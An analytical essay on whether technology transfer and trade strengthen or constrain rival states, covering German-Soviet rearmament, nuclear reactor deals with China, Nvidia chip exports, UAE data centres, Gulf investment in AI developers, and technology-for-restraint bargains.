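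Britain and France reacted slowly. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the French chief of staff told his government that, with enough money, the army might respond in about a year. Both governments came to think they had fallen behind and needed time to catch up, which was one reason they chose appeasement. Hitler saw a chance to expand before they were ready and feared he would lose it in the early 1940s.

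In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a new pact that divided Eastern Europe between them, and they invaded Poland from both sides. Stalin promised Germany a million tons of grain and nearly as much oil in return for machine tools, weapons and warships. Johnson argues that hostility to Poland, and to the powers that had won the First World War, was almost all that held the partnership together. After Poland and France fell, the two countries had little common interest left. In November 1940 Hitler tried to bring the Soviet Union into the war against Britain, but he thought Stalin demanded too much in return, and the next month he ordered his generals to prepare to invade the Soviet Union.

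Each side then fought an enemy it had helped to arm. German officers who had trained at Soviet bases led the attack, and the Red Army drew supplies from factories that German firms had equipped, as well as from Lend-Lease.

### Whether both would have rearmed anyway

The cooperation arguably changed little. Within days of taking office, Hitler told his cabinet that rearmament came before every other task. Mints points out that the tanks and aircraft Germany used at the start of the war were designed after 1933, and that none had been tested in the Soviet Union. Johnson himself names other ways the Reichswehr kept up with foreign technology, including industrial espionage and willing business partners abroad. Stalin was determined to industrialise, and Soviet engineers were also learning from American, British and French equipment.

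Germany may not have needed to hide its work abroad for so long. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the arms shipments from Russia, and the German government fell. But the Allies took no action, and the following month they withdrew their inspectors from Germany. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson recalls that another scandal in 1928 revealed that Germany was building submarines and aircraft, and the Allies again did nothing. The Reichswehr could perhaps have moved much of its research home by then, but its leaders feared that the Allies would use clear proof of treaty violations as an excuse to occupy the country.

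These points make it likely that both countries would have rearmed eventually, but they don't show that Germany would have been ready as soon. Mints accepts that the designers of the later tanks and aircraft relied heavily on research done at Kama and Lipetsk. If this research and training saved Germany two years, then without it, when Hitler wanted to enter the Rhineland in March 1936, Germany would have had roughly the forces it actually had in March 1934. France might then have been willing to stop him, or he might not have tried. Two years could have been decisive because France did not begin serious rearmament until 1936.

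Help came closer to creating an industry for the Soviet Union. The argument that the country would have developed one anyway is weakest for the early 1920s, when it was isolated and poor, and stronger for around 1930, when it had more foreign suppliers to choose from.

Cooperation can also weaken or mislead a partner. According to Mints, contacts with Germany indirectly contributed to Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938, which removed experienced commanders. Many German officers came home with contempt for the Soviet state and its army, which helped lead them to disastrously underestimate Soviet strength in 1941. Nobody planned either effect, so a helper could hardly have relied on them.

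### Westinghouse's reactors in China

In the early 2000s, the American company Westinghouse could not find a customer for its new type of nuclear reactor, the AP1000. American reactor building had almost stopped after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In 2006 the US government endorsed a deal to sell AP1000s to China and transfer the technology, so that Chinese companies could learn to build the reactors themselves. Pan, who defends American nuclear cooperation with China in The Foreign Service Journal, a magazine for diplomats, stresses that China acquired much of its American reactor technology through formal agreements like this one.

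The United States also accused China of stealing some of the reactor technology. In 2014, American prosecutors charged Chinese military hackers with breaking into Westinghouse's computers. In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019), a speech he gave as a US assistant secretary of state, Christopher Ford said the hackers took technical specifications for the AP1000 so that China could build a similar plant without paying for much of the research. He said they also took Westinghouse's confidential plans for negotiations with a Chinese state-owned firm. A buyer that knows a seller's limits can demand more technology for less money, so the theft may also have improved the terms on which China bought technology legally.

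In 2016 prosecutors charged another state-owned company, China General Nuclear, and an employee named Allen Ho with conspiring to obtain American nuclear technology illegally. Ho pleaded guilty and went to prison. His plea is stronger evidence than the charges against the hackers, which the Chinese government denied. However, Ford does not link Ho's case to the AP1000.

China has since developed its own versions of the reactor. The CAP1000 is closely based on the AP1000, and the CAP1400 is a larger successor. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), an opinion article by two China analysts, says China had a state-owned competitor to Westinghouse by 2020, and that Chinese leaders saw no sense in relying on foreign technology.

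In 2018 the US government heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. The restrictions ended several partnerships, including a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates' reactor company, to build its first reactor there. But they could not stop Chinese companies from building more reactors based on the American AP1000, because those companies already had the design, the experience of building it, and the necessary factories and workforce. In 2024 they were building CAP1000s, the Chinese version, at Haiyang, on the same site as working AP1000s.

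It is harder to say what China would have achieved without the deal. France and Russia were also selling it reactors, and Chinese companies now export the Hualong One, a separate design derived from French reactors. The Westinghouse agreement therefore probably gave China a particular advanced reactor and perhaps several years' progress, but China would probably have had a nuclear industry anyway. Force Distance Times treats the Chinese competitor as proof that cooperation was a mistake, without considering what China could have bought or built instead.

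Ford worried more about military use. He said that Chinese naval institutes were using Western civilian nuclear software to design reactors for ships, under a state policy of giving the armed forces access to civilian technology. But he also said that the reactors in China's submarines were decades behind NATO's. So in 2019 he had more evidence that China wanted a military benefit than that it had gained a large one.

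The United States also gained from the deal. Westinghouse found a buyer, and Pan says that lessons from licensing and building the reactors in China informed construction of two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle still ran tens of billions of dollars over budget and wasn't completed until 2024. Its two reactors are the only AP1000s operating outside China, which now has more of them than the United States.

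Pan also credits the wider cooperation with making Chinese nuclear power safer. In 1981 the United States began helping China set up a nuclear safety regulator, almost from nothing. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American laboratories, and some later took senior posts at home and introduced what they had learned. Ford, however, said that China's nuclear companies cut corners to expand quickly, that one of them rejected a recommended training programme for the Hualong One, and that regulators could not keep up. Both accounts may be right, since a regulator can improve greatly and still have too few people to oversee so much construction.

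The safety training started 25 years before the AP1000 deal, so the United States could have provided it without transferring a reactor design. This weakens Force Distance Times's conclusion that China's record rules out cooperation on AI safety. The article's evidence about Westinghouse concerns commercial designs and the theft of company data, so it is a better argument against sharing AI models or giving a partner access to a developer's computers than against teaching the partner how to test a system. Pan wants to revive nuclear cooperation more cautiously, concentrating on research that is far from commercial use and has limited military value.

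Even help with rules can strengthen a rival. In the 1990s, American experts advised China on controlling exports of sensitive goods, because the US government wanted China to stop selling nuclear equipment to countries such as Pakistan. China now uses the same system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

### Microsoft Research Asia

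Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, later renamed Microsoft Research Asia. Bucknall and colleagues note that American companies set up ventures in China to reach its market and draw on its talent. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Other former staff include Zhang Yaqin, who became president of Baidu, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Even if Microsoft had closed the laboratory, these people would have kept what they learned there about running research.

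In 2015 a team led by Kaiming He at the laboratory solved a problem that had held back AI research everywhere. A neural network processes information through a series of layers, and more layers should let it learn more complicated patterns. But researchers found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made a network perform worse, even on the examples used to train it. The team built in shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers past them and add it to their output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the result is x + F(x). The layers then have to learn only a correction to x, and if no correction is needed they can leave x almost unchanged. The team trained one of these "residual networks" with 152 layers.

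In 2015, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", which described shortcuts that carry data past some of a neural network's layers. Developers around the world adopted the method, and the large language models that American and Chinese companies now sell all use such shortcuts. One of the researchers, Kaiming He, moved to Facebook and later to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His co-author Jian Sun joined Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that the US government later placed under export restrictions.

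How much Microsoft's laboratory in China strengthened the country depends on where its researchers would otherwise have worked. If most would have emigrated to the United States, Microsoft helped China keep talent it would have lost. If they would have stayed in Chinese universities and companies, Microsoft got several years of their work and gave them better training in return. Kai-Fu Lee had made his career in the United States before he ran the laboratory, so even the success of its best-known alumni isn't entirely due to their time there.

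Residual networks probably did little to change the American lead, because both countries could use them at once. But a shared advance can still matter to a cautious developer, because if it brings every developer forward by a year, everyone has a year less to learn how to control more powerful systems.

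## Whether trade in chips and capital keeps a rival state dependent

Microsoft could not take back what its researchers in Beijing had learned. A chip supplier seems better placed, because AI developers want newer chips every year or two and the supplier can refuse the next order. Some American officials and executives therefore favour selling to a state they distrust. Their argument has four premises:

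1. The rival will buy or build comparable chips anyway.
2. Buying from the seller slows the rival's own chip industry.
3. Dependence gives the seller leverage.
4. The seller would use that leverage in time.

The claim that the rival will get chips anyway is hard to reconcile with the claim that selling them gives the seller leverage. A threat to stop sales would not worry a rival that could easily replace the chips, and if the rival can't replace them, each sale adds to its power now. The argument for leverage can still work if good substitutes are several years away and sales delay them further, because the seller then has a useful threat in the meantime.

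Stopping chip sales mainly slows the growth of a rival's computing power, because the chips it already has last for years. Suppose a rival has 100 units of computing power and is adding 25 a quarter, 15 of them from imported chips. If the seller discovers a dangerous project three months before it is finished and stops all sales that day, the rival will end the quarter with 110 units instead of 125, which would barely delay the project. Renting out computing power gives more immediate leverage. If the rival had been renting 60 of its 100 units from data centres abroad, their owners could reduce it to 40 units the same afternoon.

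### Nvidia's chips in China

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. The United States has restricted exports of its best chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

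Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the change in a television interview, saying he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the change to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. China had therefore used American dependence on its magnets to obtain the chips.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained hidden ways to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did, but officials discouraged Chinese companies from ordering the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

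In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The details came in a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then the agency had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. Under the rule it considered each case, provided that the exporter met several conditions:

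- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment to confirm what the chips could do.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, so that banned organisations could not use the chips remotely.

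The exporter also had to list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Separately, the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Most of these terms protect American customers or confirm what is being shipped. Once the chips arrive, the US government has to rely largely on the buyer's own screening, and the conditions give it no way to switch the chips off.

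The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Chinese government then held up the deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA.

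Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China under these licences in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The figure includes other chips of the same generation. If each chip sold for $30,000, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, and the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $18 billion. So the stockpile cannot consist mainly of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stockpile as revenue, or Reuters' two anonymous sources may have overstated its size.

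On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had left the week before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes him as the loudest advocate of exports to China. The lost sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter, so the company could afford to stop.

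### Whether the sales held back Chinese chipmakers

Huang mainly argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. He told a podcast in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had earlier said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and valued that market at about $50 billion a year. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in January that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem", meaning the software, suppliers and developers that go with the chips.

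Critics reply that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, cannot produce enough for American competition to matter much. Kessler himself told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Chinese manufacturers are short of advanced production equipment and of the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imports add to China's computing power without slowing Huawei's production.

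Nvidia has a stronger case on software. Developers write programs for a particular kind of chip, and moving them to another takes months of work. If Chinese engineers keep using Nvidia's tools, Huawei gets less help finding and fixing faults in its own tools. This could slow Chinese progress even with Huawei's factories at full capacity. But the effect would take years to build up, while China can use imported chips immediately.

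Beijing also chose a policy that limited the damage to its own industry. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Companies could use them to train models, but the government wanted them to give priority to Chinese chips for inference, which means running finished models. China would thus import chips for training, where its own were weakest, and reserve much of the remaining demand for domestic suppliers. The argument that imports slow a rival's industry therefore depends on the rival's government letting them displace domestic chips.

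This caution has left China with less computing power. On paper an H200 is about a third faster than a Huawei 910C, so the chips in Hong Kong would match about 800,000 910Cs, more than Huawei planned to make all year. If the stockpile is as large as Reuters reports, Beijing's import policy kept more H200s out of China during 2026 than American licensing rules did.

Chinese companies still wanted American hardware. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The companies accept a dependence that their government considers dangerous. If the United States wants to keep China dependent, it has to overcome that government's resistance, which becomes harder each time an American official explains the strategy in public.

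### Smuggling, rented computers and copied models

A ban on sales does not stop all of a rival's imports. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Prices are better evidence of how well the restrictions work. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed it to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The figures come from one anonymous source, and rising demand for AI would have raised prices anyway. Still, buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if Huawei's chips were as good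 or smuggled ones were plentiful. This counts against the premise that China will get comparable chips despite the restrictions.

Smuggling and renting reduce what a sale adds to the rival's computing power. Suppose a seller refuses an order for 100,000 chips, and the rival replaces 60,000 of them by smuggling in 20,000, renting the equivalent of 30,000 abroad and making an extra 10,000 itself. Accepting the order would then have added only 40,000 chips. If the seller's government stops the renting, the same sale adds 70,000. Better enforcement therefore strengthens the case against selling, because the rival can replace less of what the seller withholds.

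In November 2026 the United States tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Companies now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, because the government thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere.

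Renting to Chinese companies may have mattered far more than direct sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at under $10 billion a year. The forecast covers all the rules, including the new licences for South-East Asia, so only part of the forecast loss would come from Chinese tenants. Kress expected no loss of revenue, because Nvidia had other customers waiting.

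The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A foreign data centre that starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This threat gives a data centre in Malaysia good reason to comply if it hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but less reason if it plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

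Distillation also weakens a chip ban, because a developer that copies from American models in this way needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

A developer that copies a model through distillation still needs chips to train its own model and serve customers. If a Chinese developer can get the data but not the chips, it may release a good model but lack the computing power to run it for many people. Selling it the chips removes that limit, so American officials can't conclude that chip sales do no harm just because they expect distillation to continue.

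### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), an authoritarian monarchy, is far less able than China to build its own frontier models. American critics of selling it chips worry more that it could pass technology to China or gain leverage over American companies by hosting their computers.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a site near Abu Dhabi for up to five gigawatts of data centres. The first project there, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster. G42, a technology group whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

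The United States had already used its leverage over G42. American officials feared the company's links with China, and G42 agreed to remove its Huawei equipment while negotiating a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, which was completed in 2024. G42 made this concession before it received what it wanted, when a supplier has the most leverage. It could secretly renew its Chinese contacts later, so the United States still has to monitor it.

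Washington quickly loosened its later conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) announced that the UAE government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 could receive advanced chips without individual licences. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, reports that certain American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and their local subsidiaries could do the same. The approval does not cover other Emirati state-owned companies.

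G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. As American companies they would be easier to prosecute, fine or compel to hand over records. But many of their staff and machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, under the authority of its rulers. The stricter American rules of November did not affect these approved buyers but required licences for other shipments to the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

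The July rule justifies this generosity by praising the UAE's export controls and its part in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. It also cites Emirati investment in the United States, which it puts at more than $1 trillion. The United States evidently considered what it stood to gain from the UAE, so the UAE had leverage of its own.

Much less has been built than these agreements suggest. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 per cent of the planned campus, were due by the end of 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported in October that this phase was nearly finished, but its account came from an executive at an Emirati state-owned AI company. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said it was unclear how far the work had got and that everything beyond the first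 gigawatt was still only planned. By July, the UAE had announced that a first batch of new American chips had arrived. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use now.

War has also changed the plan. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target the following month. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that by September the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Spreading chips out makes them harder to destroy but less efficient for large training runs, and it gives inspectors more buildings to visit.

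### Who could seize, inspect or switch off what

If relations broke down, each party would have a different kind of control over an American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi.

| Party | What it could do | What it would find difficult |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Stop new chips and withdraw approvals; use its export control officer in the UAE to check on shipments | Entering a site without Emirati consent, or disabling chips already there |
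| American operator | Lock users out, erase its models and stop software support | Removing the machines if the UAE objected |
| UAE government | Take over the buildings and cut off the power | Replacing the chips, or recovering models the operator had erased |
| Iran | Damage the site or force it to close | Making any use of it |

The American operator could respond fastest, by locking out its users within minutes, although that would cut off its own customers too. Erasing the models in time is less certain, because armed men in the building might disconnect the machines first. A copied model would remain useful after the operator had gone. It is therefore safer for the operator to run less capable models in Abu Dhabi than to keep its most valuable unreleased ones there.

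No American company can lock G42 out in this way where G42 runs the machines itself. Washington could refuse it new chips and threaten its future as an American company, but the installed chips would keep working. Nvidia says its chips have no "kill switch", partly because customers everywhere would fear one. A seller that could reliably disable its chips would struggle to find buyers willing to rely on them.

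The UAE is also becoming dependent on American AI services. In November 2026 its state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use an OpenAI platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). OpenAI could suspend such a service much faster than the United States could deplete a stock of chips. But ADNOC could keep its older systems ready, and specialists still make its important decisions, so a sudden suspension would probably be expensive but not stop the flow of oil.

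### When a developer takes the money

Trade can also make the cautious side dependent. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message from Dario Amodei telling Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The company had reportedly ruled out Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, though an Abu Dhabi fund bought some Anthropic shares that year from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

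Amodei's reason was the cost of staying at the frontier. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up without some of it. He acknowledged that the decision would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was not thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

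He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments that controlled part of the AI supply chain could use it to gain military power or put pressure on democracies. But Anthropic would accept purely financial investment that gave the investor no control. Such an investor would earn a return without receiving AI capability, and a shareholder without voting rights cannot seize a model or switch off a computer.

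Amodei also saw how the distinction might fail. An investor that might contribute to the next round has some influence even without votes, and Anthropic might find it harder to refuse that investor's requests for more. He proposed to take what money Anthropic could get without concessions and to refuse any the investors asked for. He expected accusations of hypocrisy. He also described a race to the bottom, in which AI companies gained an advantage by building ever closer ties with Gulf governments. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted everyone to hold back but had failed to bring that about, and now had to live with the result.

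That is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and critics can fairly object that it has no obvious stopping point. If Anthropic must take Gulf money because its competitors do, the same argument could later justify a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The charge of hypocrisy is also reasonable, since in January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Still, he can consistently oppose giving an authoritarian state computing power while accepting its money, as long as the money doesn't buy influence and the state doesn't spend its profits on something just as harmful.

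Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, which valued the company at $183 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The Qatari fund invested again, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, co-led the round with other investors. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the July export rule provides for favourable review of applications to send MGX chips and servers.

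An investor that put $1 billion into Anthropic in September would have had shares worth about $1.9 billion on paper five months later, assuming the company issued no other new shares. A state can spend such gains on anything, including its own AI projects or surveillance. If Anthropic had refused the money, a Gulf fund could have bought shares in another successful technology company, so investing in Anthropic increased its power only by the difference between the two returns.

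An investor's influence over a developer depends on how easily the developer could replace the investor's money. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion for data centres it has already ordered, and a state fund offers $4 billion of it. If other investors would supply the full $10 billion on similar terms, the fund has almost no leverage. If they would supply only $8 billion, the developer is $2 billion short, and the fund can ask for favours in return for supplying the rest. A developer can protect itself by finding other investors before it orders the data centres.

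### How quickly each side could withdraw

| Relationship | Who depended on whom in late 2026 | What could stop quickly | What would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips in China | Chinese developers on American chips; American manufacturers on Chinese rare earths | New shipments at once, and rented computing within months | Delivered chips, for several years |
| Abu Dhabi data centres | The UAE on American chips, software and military protection; the US government on Emirati investment and support to a lesser degree | New chips and access to American models | Buildings, power stations and installed chips |
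| Gulf investment in Anthropic | Anthropic on future funding, to an unknown degree | The next investment | The investors' existing shares, until they sell them |

China can stop buying American chips at any time, as it largely did with the H200, but its developers then have less computing power until Huawei and others can make up the difference, which will probably take years. The United States would also need years to open enough mines and factories to replace Chinese rare earths. Each government can therefore hurt the other faster than it can end its own dependence, so an American threat to cut off chips may bring a Chinese threat to cut off rare-earth magnets.

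The balance in Abu Dhabi could change much faster, because most of the planned data centres have not been built yet. OpenAI could probably move the work of a 200-megawatt site elsewhere within months, at some cost. If American companies came to rely on five gigawatts there, they might need years to build replacements at home, and the UAE could demand large concessions for keeping the power on.

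## Exchanging technology for restraint, and detecting cheating

A government that withholds chips from a rival gives it a reason to make its own. The government could instead offer technology on condition that the rival stays away from the most dangerous kind of AI. Stafford and Trager study this bargain in a model of a long race in which new technology benefits its owner but exposes everyone to risk. No court or world government enforces the deal, so each side must stand to lose more than it gains by breaking it. They argue that such a deal can work in some cases where paying the side that is behind would not.

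### Why knowledge can work where money fails

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the follower is six months behind and racing is worth 20 units to it. Stopping it from racing is worth 40 to the leader, which would otherwise risk losing and suffer from the follower's accidents. Any transfer from the leader to the follower worth between 20 and 40 units would seem to leave both better off.

If the leader pays 30 at once, the follower can take the money and race anyway, for a total of 50. If the leader promises to pay 30 after several years of restraint, the follower will have fallen too far behind by then to threaten a race, so the leader will have no reason to pay. The same commitment problem arises when power shifts between states.

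Annual payments sometimes solve this problem. Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader pulls so far ahead that the follower can no longer race. The payments stop when that happens, so a payment of 5 a year would last five years on average. A follower that has just received this year's 5 can expect another 20 if it keeps waiting, as much as it would get by racing. The leader expects to pay 25 in total, well below the 40 the deal is worth to it.

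If progress is faster and the yearly chance is 60 per cent, the leader has to pay 30 a year to hold the follower back, for an expected total of 50, which is too much. No payments work if both sides know exactly when the follower's threat will run out. The follower would take the money and race in the last year before that date, so the earlier payments would buy only a delay.

Now suppose the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The follower stays six months behind without doing the dangerous research itself, so it could start racing next year from the same position. Racing would still be worth 20 to the follower, and preventing that would still be worth 40 to the leader, so the leader has as much reason to keep its word in the tenth year as in the first.

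Suppose these discoveries are worth 3 a year to the follower and cost the leader 3 a year in lost profits. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the leader wins the race, the deal lasts ten years on average. A follower that has received this year's discoveries expects another 27 if it keeps the deal, compared with 20 from racing. The leader expects to lose 30 but gain 40. If the yearly chance of the race ending is instead 30 per cent, the follower expects only 7 more from the deal and does better by racing. The deal therefore suits a long race better than one that is nearly over.

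The follower also has to accept that the leader will probably win. If it expects a victorious leader to overthrow its government, racing may be worth 60 to it instead of 20, and it won't hold back in exchange for discoveries worth 27.

### How far apart the two sides can be

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The same example shows why. Suppose the shared discoveries are worth 27 to the follower and sharing them lowers the leader's payoff by 30, whatever the gap. Suppose also that the follower's research brings in at least as much as the follower spends on it, so it would race however far behind it was.

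| Gap | Value of racing to the follower | Value to the leader of stopping it | Does the follower accept? | Does the leader accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35 | 55 | No | Yes |
| 6 months | 20 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months | 8 | 28 | Yes | No |

A close follower won't give up because it has a good chance of winning, while the leader won't share its technology with a distant follower that poses little threat. The leader's figures count the accidents that the follower's research would cause as a loss of 20. If that loss were 35, the leader would share at any distance. If the research itself left the follower worse off, the follower would give up without a deal once it was far enough behind.

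The upper limit on the gap is a problem for anyone who wants a large lead before negotiating. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the time the United States had one, it might no longer think China's restraint was worth trading technology for, and China might keep racing.

Both sides can also cheat, but Stafford and Trager find that neither needs to monitor the other perfectly. A follower that secretly continued the forbidden research would keep receiving the leader's discoveries until somebody caught it, but it would have to pay for the research, risk an accident that exposed it, and keep the results out of its products. If the secret work cost the follower 8 and the better chance of winning were worth only 5, the follower would keep the deal even if nobody was watching.

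The leader can cheat by keeping a discovery secret. To guard against this, the two sides could agree that the leader must share something useful every six months or the deal ends. But an unlucky leader with nothing new to share would look the same as a dishonest one, so the deal could collapse without anyone having cheated.

Deciding what to share is harder with AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Access to a model on the leader's own servers is more like an annual payment than shared knowledge, because it teaches the follower little about building a model and the leader can withdraw it at any time.

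The bargain also requires separating the technology the leader shares from the technology the follower gives up. This is hard in AI because a better training method may help a company build both a translation service and a system that can do AI research by itself. Governments have found it easier to separate the two in nuclear technology, though not perfectly.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It began as an American and Soviet plan to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without, and wanted something in return. Under the final text, they get a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. They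 agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The states with weapons also promise to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, concedes that the system has failed to stop several countries, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

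The treaty was not the only cause of this restraint. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea hard in the 1970s to stop their weapons work. At first, suppliers also gave nuclear technology to countries that had promised very little restraint in return. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. After that, the main suppliers began to attach stricter conditions to their exports.

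Critics argue that civilian nuclear assistance spread the weapons it was supposed to prevent. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying an ordinary power reactor seemed to raise the risk. A country with reactors and engineers can build a bomb more cheaply, so its leaders may be more tempted to try when they feel threatened.

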